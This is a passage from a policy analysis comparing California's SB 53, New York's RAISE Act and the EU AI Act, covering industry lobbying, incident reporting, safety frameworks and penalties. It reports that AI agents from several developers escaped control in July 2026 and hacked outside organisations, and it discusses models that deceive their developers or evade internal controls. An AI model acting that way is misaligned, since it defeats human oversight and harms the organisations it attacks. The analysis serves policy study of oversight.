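The changes to whistleblower protections also excluded people well placed to notice a problem. The committee pointed out that outside testers and auditors would have no protection under the bill. Engineers who work on a product rather than on its risks do not qualify either. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments weakened safeguards critics had sought.

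A few edits instead made the bill stricter. The July text counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the final text lowered that threshold to 50. Legislators also added an explicit duty to "comply with" the published framework, where the July text had required companies only to write, implement and publish one. Without that duty, the state would find it harder to punish a company that ignored its own rules.

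The cuts did not satisfy the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. In their joint letter, the trade associations complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. That is the maximum fine, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is, so a clerical error would be unlikely to incur it. They argued more convincingly that the bill could miss a small developer with a dangerous model, because it exempted companies with less revenue from most duties. Newsom's own experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size.

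Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weaker bill to tech industry lobbying. The committee's explanation supports this, though it does not identify which company or association secured each cut. OpenAI's role is particularly hard to trace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described SB 53 as a law that OpenAI "once opposed". The legislature's September 2025 list of registered opponents does not include OpenAI, but a company can also lobby in private or through an association.

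New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version both houses passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, and protected contractors as well as employees. An earlier version had also required outside audits, but that requirement was dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. As in California, legislators kept the duty to publish a safety framework but gave up much of the means of checking compliance and punishing violations.

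### Subpoenas, elections and the EU Code

Companies also pressure people who propose and support laws. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk over its restructuring. Calvin, by then at Encode, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. He said OpenAI was demanding his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. The Midas Project said OpenAI had asked it for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others it had spoken to about the restructuring.

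Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode denied that Musk funded it. OpenAI had some reason to ask about links to Musk, since he was suing the company and owned a competitor. But his possible involvement does not explain why OpenAI needed an advocate's conversations with legislators about a safety bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit has to spend time and legal fees answering a subpoena, and other groups might criticise the company less to avoid being subpoenaed.

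AI companies and investors have funded election groups on both sides of the debate over safety laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that prefers one national framework to separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Campaigning against a legislator can influence legislation even when the legislator wins, because other politicians see that sponsoring a safety bill might bring them similar opposition.

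In the November 2026 midterms, Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was leaving, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. Pelosi had been one of the bill's best-known opponents. Wiener's victory shows that a politician can write AI safety laws and still win in the industry's home city. One race in a heavily Democratic city is weak evidence of what the committees' spending achieved across the country.

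In Europe, companies fought over the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they meet the AI Act. In July 2025, a week before the European Commission was due to publish the Code, dozens of European businesses, including the French developer Mistral AI, asked for important parts of the Act to be paused for two years. The Commission did not agree to the pause at the time, and Mistral signed the Code.

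Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was still bound by the Act. It could not rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it could argue that another method was adequate.

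### The companies ask for more

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one target of the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting duty, according to Constantin. The public learned of OpenAI's incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

The September 2025 amendments may partly explain why California's AI safety law didn't cover the first hacks by rogue AI. The earlier text covered a loss of control that caused damage to "rights in money or property", and a company that has to investigate a break-in and repair its systems can plausibly claim such damage. The final text requires death or injury. Lawyers could have disputed whether the earlier wording applied, but the state would have had an argument. Wiener said in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first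 rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin called OpenAI the first major developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

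Two years earlier, OpenAI had told Wiener that states should leave frontier models to the federal government. Its new position was a real but limited change. It proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which closely describes what its own models had just done. The definition would not cover the theft of a model's weights, or a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone else. After the hacks, California was likely to tighten the law whatever OpenAI did, and a company that makes the first proposal has a better chance of influencing the final text.

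Newsom went further than OpenAI had asked. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September he ordered agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He wanted proposals for outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on their safety frameworks, wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control, and a "kill switch". Legislators had cut audits from SB 53 a year earlier, and the kill switch resembles the shutdown duty in the bill he had vetoed. *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the order did not impose a shutdown duty.

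By 2026, company leaders were asking for more than disclosure. Several developers backed Illinois's frontier AI law that year. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Kuang reported that several industry leaders endorsed the call within days. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). President Trump dismissed the calls as a "conspiracy".

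### Sincere concern or regulatory capture?

In November Amodei followed the call with a plan for legislation. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control over its own regulation and uses it for private advantage, for instance by securing rules that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot. Lofgren and Eshoo had raised a similar worry about SB 1047. They wrote that if only a few large companies have to comply with a law, those companies may influence the regulator "to protect their power".

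Anthropic's own letters give some support to the charge. The company told California legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", so the law would cost it little but make less careful competitors spend more. It also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work. Both statements can be true, and a company would want the same law whether it sincerely worried about being undercut or hoped to burden its rivals.

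The details of the bills fit the charge less well. A company trying to keep newcomers out would want rules that bind small developers. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic praised its exemptions for smaller companies. The complaint that small developers were exempt came from trade associations opposing the bill. Anthropic helped to bind Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, competitors that can easily afford to write a safety framework.

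There is much better evidence that companies acted from a simpler self-interest and wanted the law to require less of them. Anthropic sought more time to report incidents and whistleblower protections that covered fewer people, and it worried about how mandatory audits would work. OpenAI opposed state regulation until an incident made the existing rules hard to defend. Neither company's position would have kept newcomers out of the market.

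Unlike a disclosure law, a slowdown could benefit the leading companies by preserving their lead. Musk's support is harder to explain this way because xAI's models are behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though a slowdown might also give a trailing company time to catch up. Anthropic's willingness in 2024 to accept liability for catastrophes is better evidence of sincerity than any endorsement in 2026, because liability could have cost it a lot of money, while a company that supports a general slowdown loses nothing until a law or an agreement delays one of its own models.

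## How do US state laws turn a company's own policy into a legal duty?

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law sets the limits a framework must contain. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to satisfy SB 53 and kept their older policies as voluntary ones.

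### Which companies, models and risks SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major changes. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the developer's revenue, combined with that of affiliates such as a parent company, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

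Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no fine under the act.

If a developer found a way to train a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, the duties would not apply to that model, whatever the company's revenue. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

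Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning in the act. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
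- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal gang used a model to plan a billion-dollar hack but directed every step, the hack would probably fall outside this definition, because people would be supervising it. A thousand separate frauds worth $2 million each would also fall outside it, because no single incident would be large enough. The act also excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and drops in a company's share price.

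### What developers must publish and report

The act requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including setting and testing risk thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting model weights, and managing the risks of using its own models internally. It does not require any particular threshold or safeguard. A company that rarely uses outside assessors can satisfy the requirement on that subject by saying so.

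The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Every developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outsiders were involved, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A system card containing this information is enough. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

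A release means making the model available to outsiders, so a model that only employees use needs no public report. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and reports to the office. The public cannot obtain them, because the act exempts them from California's public records law.

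Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. So does deception by a model that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

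Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before any harm has occurred. It is also the hardest kind to recognise, because a model that successfully deceives its developer leaves little evidence to report.

### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their framework. A developer has a defence only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim can still break the law. The act has no equivalent defence for a company that fails to follow its framework by honest mistake, although the size of the fine depends on how serious the violation was.

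The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer must not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

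A covered employee who is punished for making a report can sue and recover legal fees. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on it, and share reports with directors every quarter, except that a report doesn't go to any director accused in it.

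Employees outside the narrow definition still have some protection. SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. The general law doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, so a product engineer who reported that the company was ignoring its framework would be protected, but one who reported that the framework was too weak might not be.

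### A worked example

A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its published framework contains the rule from the earlier example, that only vetted security firms may use a model that can break into a well-defended company network. In testing, the model breaks into such a network. A competitor is about to release a similar model, so the company puts its own on sale to everyone. It leaves the failed test out of its system card, and a spokesperson tells reporters that the release complied with the framework.

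| What the company did | Duty it breached | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sold the model to everyone | To comply with its own framework, section 22757.12(a) | $1 million |
| Left the test out of the system card | To summarise the results of its risk assessments, section 22757.12(c)(2) | $1 million |
| Told reporters it had complied | Not to mislead people about its compliance, section 22757.12(e)(1)(B) | $1 million |

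The company would pay at most $3 million, or 0.15% of its annual revenue, if each row counts as one violation. The act does not specify how to count violations. The attorney general might argue that each day the model was on sale was a separate violation, and the company would answer that it released the model once.

For the largest developers, the sum is even smaller relative to revenue. Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, a rate at which a company takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. A proven violation would hurt the company mostly by damaging its reputation and helping anyone suing it under another law.

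Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A hospital whose network the model later broke into could not claim anything under SB 53, though it would keep any rights it has under other laws. The penalty clause provides only for fines. To have the model taken off the market, the attorney general would have to use another law, such as the one on unfair competition. If the company had fired the tester who objected to the release, the tester could bring a separate case.

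If a customer then used the model to steal $10 million from a bank, the company would not have to report the theft to the state, because nobody died or was injured and the loss was far below $1 billion.

### The company decides what it is bound to

The company could have sold the same model without breaching its framework if it had left the rule out or worded it more vaguely. If it had promised only to "take appropriate measures" when a model could break into networks, for example, the attorney general would have had to prove that those measures were inappropriate.

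The company could also have deleted the rule the day before the release. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a change, so the model could have been on sale for four weeks before the public saw the new text. It would still have had to summarise the failed test in its system card, which might have led someone to ask what had happened to the rule.

The required justification is a limited safeguard because it explains why a framework changed but may not list what changed. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their changes were no more complete after SB 53 took effect. On the strict standard, they missed 60% of material changes in three revisions made before January 2026 and 67% in five made after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, and more than a third of the later changes came from version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not the document Anthropic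 uses to comply with SB 53. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment.

A company can also leave a promise in a document that the duty to comply does not cover. Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a document they could use this way.

#### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It wrote that this document would be its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

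The binding document covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, including cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, for which the voluntary policy has no thresholds. By July 2026 it also covered harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic (2026). It sets out capability tiers for these risks and describes how Anthropic approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Zhu found that Anthropic moved at least one set of commitments, on security audits, from the voluntary policy into the binding document when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The move should make those commitments easier to enforce, but Anthropic did not mention it in its account of the rewrite.

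The voluntary policy still contains many of Anthropic's more demanding promises. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company undertakes to:

- delay development and release in the two competitive situations it has defined;
- publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and explain whether the benefits justify it;
- hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures;
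- show the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees;
- impose no agreement that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public;
- publish any change to the policy by the day it takes effect, where SB 53 allows 30 days.

SB 53's duty to comply covers these promises only if the compliance framework repeats them. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and argues that it defines tiers of risk while "attaching no binding mitigations". Anthropic says the framework explains the company's approach to mitigations. Both accounts can be true, because a company can explain its approach without committing to a particular safeguard.

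Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for keeping two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something like a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, while SB 53's definition starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the dangers it considers most important and meet other legal requirements separately.

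When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. By "these commitments" it meant transparency practices in general. Two months later it dropped the general promise to pause from its voluntary policy. It explained that change openly and at length, but other changes in the same revision were much less visible. Zhu counted 86 material changes and found that Anthropic's account did not identify 58 of them on the strict standard and 27 on the lenient one. One of the 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

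Outsiders also have trouble checking earlier versions of the binding document. According to Zhu, the document went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic withdrew the first three from the website that hosted them. A log lists the changes, but the public can no longer compare it with the old texts. Someone who now accused Anthropic of breaking the framework in March 2026 might be unable to find the wording that applied then, though the attorney general could presumably demand it.

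#### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI (2026) published its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF), on 28 May, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires, and that the new document applied the "relevant parts". The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

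The table compares it with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers; for hacking and biological weapons, the upper two closely match High and Critical |
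| Release | Safeguards required before release at High | No release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Development | Safeguards also required during development at Critical | No rule tied to a tier |
| Misalignment safeguards for a model with High hacking ability | Required, though OpenAI says only if the model also has long-range autonomy | No specific rule |
| Outside experts | Use is at OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |

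The binding document contains a rule against release, but it does not define an acceptable level of risk or connect any of its tiers to a particular safeguard. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Even with proof that a model was dangerous, the attorney general could probably establish a violation only by showing that OpenAI itself had judged the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway, or had never made the judgement at all.

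OpenAI's promises about procedure are easier to enforce because an investigator could check each one against the company's records. OpenAI promises to test covered models before release, record why it considers their risks acceptable, encrypt model weights, and publish a log of material changes with its reasons. The log goes slightly beyond SB 53, which requires only a justification for such changes.

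The split matters for disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex because the contested wording on misalignment safeguards does not appear in the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI released a similar model today, critics could still accuse it of breaking its voluntary policy, but they would find it harder to show that it had broken the law. They might argue that the two documents should be read together, since the new one refers readers to the old one for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions. OpenAI would reply that it has named only the new one as its framework under the act.

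#### How the law can still reach a voluntary policy

SB 53's ban on false statements applies to anything a frontier developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic would break the law if it wrote in a voluntary risk report that its filters against biological weapons were running when it knew they were switched off.

The clause protects the public better against lies about current safeguards than against broken promises, which are harder to punish. If a company sincerely intended to pause in some future situation but later changed its mind, its original statement was not false when the company made it.

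### The case for flexible duties

Supporters of SB 53 argue that legislators could not have written good technical rules in 2025. Anthropic made this argument when it proposed a similar federal law, saying that safety practices "remain in their early stages" and that standards should be able to change with them. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball considers the lack of prescribed standards arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to identify the best ones.

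Anthropic's policy offers some support for keeping specific thresholds out of the law. After more than two years of running a safety framework, the company wrote in version 3 that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. If California had copied Anthropic's 2025 thresholds into law, the legislature might have had to revise them within a year. Critics could answer that such a law would have been useful because Anthropic could not have removed a threshold just as it became hard to show that its models were below it.

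Flexible duties may also encourage companies to promise more. If every sentence in a company's safety policy could lead to a fine, its lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. A separate voluntary document, such as Anthropic's non-binding "roadmap", lets a company set goals it might miss. This is a good reason to keep aspirations out of the binding document, but a weaker reason to leave out a safeguard the company already has and expects to maintain.

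The other main defence is that SB 53 gathers evidence for better rules later. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refers to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment" and says further legislation might be necessary for smaller companies. It also acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, which the act encourages but does not directly require.

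Some of this evidence is already public, because each covered release comes with a summary of its risk assessments. The rest will come later. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must report on whistleblower complaints. Both reports will combine cases and remove names, so readers will learn how often incidents and complaints occurred, but perhaps not what went wrong at which company.

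The narrow definition of an incident weakens this defence. None of the July 2026 escapes by AI agents triggered the duty to report, so the state received no information about them under the law, even though they are the clearest example so far of the new dangers it was meant to reveal. Legislators could widen the definition without telling companies how to build or test their models, so the case for flexible safety rules does not justify such limited reporting.

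### How New York's RAISE Act differs

New York's law has the same basic design. Gallagher describes both acts as requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. After the changes that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, it also uses California's $500 million revenue line. These are the main differences:

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
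|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Oversight | The Office of Emergency Services, an existing disaster agency, receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services assesses large developers and reports every year |
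| Who can sue for penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The shorter deadline will probably matter outside New York, because a developer that has to tell one state about an incident within three days has little reason to wait two weeks to tell another. It may also find it hard to keep the news from the public in the meantime.

Even the higher penalty for repeat violations, $3 million, is about 80 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

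New York's new office could make more difference than either. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly handles fires, floods and earthquakes, and SB 53 does not require it to judge whether a company's framework is any good. New York will have staff whose job is to examine frontier developers, inside a department that already supervises banks and insurers. They could notice when a company moves a promise out of its binding framework or replaces a number with a vague phrase, and ask why. But the companies will still write the frameworks, and New York, unlike Illinois, does not require an independent audit.

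## How does the European Union bind the companies?

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for developers of the most capable models, whatever their own policies promise. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and can fine a company with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no order against a model, and it was unclear how far the Act applies to models that cause harm during testing.

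### The duties in the AI Act

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Under Article 53, every such company must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- tell businesses that build products on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
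- publish a summary of the material it used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that could come from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

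The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

Article 55 places four further duties on developers of these models. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

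The developer of the network-breaking model could escape SB 53 by leaving the rule about vetted security firms out of its framework, but it could not escape Article 55 that way. If it sold the model to everyone without effective safeguards, the Commission could argue that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, even if the company had made no promises. But Article 55 does not define how much mitigation is enough, so the Commission might have to persuade the EU's courts that the company had done too little.

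These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could engage with companies only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific steps. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53. Its third chapter, on safety and security, covers Article 55, so that chapter matters only to companies whose models pose systemic risk.

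Under the safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, compares the results with the risk tiers it has defined, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report with the results and its reasoning, normally before the model goes on the market.

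Unlike SB 53, the Code also requires the company to have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

The Code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
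| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A signatory would therefore have to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if the theft has not caused the death or injury that would trigger a report under SB 53.

Other parts of the chapter concern how the company is run. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires a company to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and providing assurance that the whole system works. A board committee might oversee the risks, the head of research might own them, a chief risk officer might monitor them, and an internal auditor might check that the whole system works.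 The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The study set out to determine how companies should interpret the commitment more than a year after the Code appeared, so even this detailed text can be read in more than one way.

Under the Code, each company still decides what risk is acceptable, but the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and can object that its risk tiers are too lenient to satisfy Article 55.

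### Who signed, and what they gain

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no large Chinese developer.

A signatory gains a recognised way of showing that it complies. The Commission can focus on whether the company follows the Code rather than assess its methods from scratch. It can also consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

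Signing the Code does not protect a company that then ignores it. Article 89 of the *EU AI Act* allows the AI Office to monitor whether companies adhere to the Code. A company that breaches the Code does not automatically breach the Act, but it would lose its main evidence that it complies with the Act.

In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies that did not sign the Code show compliance through a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with the Code's and explains any differences. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the choice as signing the Code or "complying with its three chapters another way". If the AI Office takes that view, a company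 that refuses to sign can use different methods but must still achieve most of what the Code requires.

### The powers in force since August 2026

If the Commission suspects that the developer of the network-breaking model has sold it without adequate safeguards, it can use Article 91 to demand the test results and the company's internal assessment. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must provide access.

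The next step is usually a structured dialogue, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The company can offer, for example, to limit the model to vetted firms, and the Commission can make that voluntary commitment binding. If the dialogue fails, Article 93 allows the Commission to order the company to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

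A recall would work reasonably well for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access. It would achieve much less with a model that people have already downloaded.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if the company breaches its duties, disobeys an order, refuses access to a model, or gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing to provide information is punishable on its own, so the Commission does not first have to prove that the model was dangerous.

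The table compares the largest possible penalties for a company with annual turnover of 20 billion, in euros for the EU and in dollars for the two states.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €600 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Share of annual turnover | 3% | 0.005% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
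| Time the company takes to earn it | 11 days | 26 minutes | 26 minutes, then 80 minutes |

California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the same number in dollars. The EU figure is a maximum, and an actual fine must be proportionate to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. For a company that earns a large part of its revenue in Europe, the EU's power to take a model off the market could matter more than the fine. That power would also be harder to use, because European businesses that depend on the model would lose it.

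### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. That date fits a statement by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts give 29 August, which must be too late. Others give 1 September, which is when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

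Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of them were probably not asked about severe risks, because Euractiv described two sets of questions, and the set sent to this group was about copyright. The group included developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

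Only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

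These are sensible first questions because the answers, which are not public, would let the AI Office compare a company's actual practice with its public framework. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and a company that ignores one does not face an immediate fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission would first send another request, and could fine the company if it did not answer that.

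The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen said in August that it had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them, and in September it would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations during the summer. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

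The Commission also hardened its public tone. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (quoted by Cornelißen). On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

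### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

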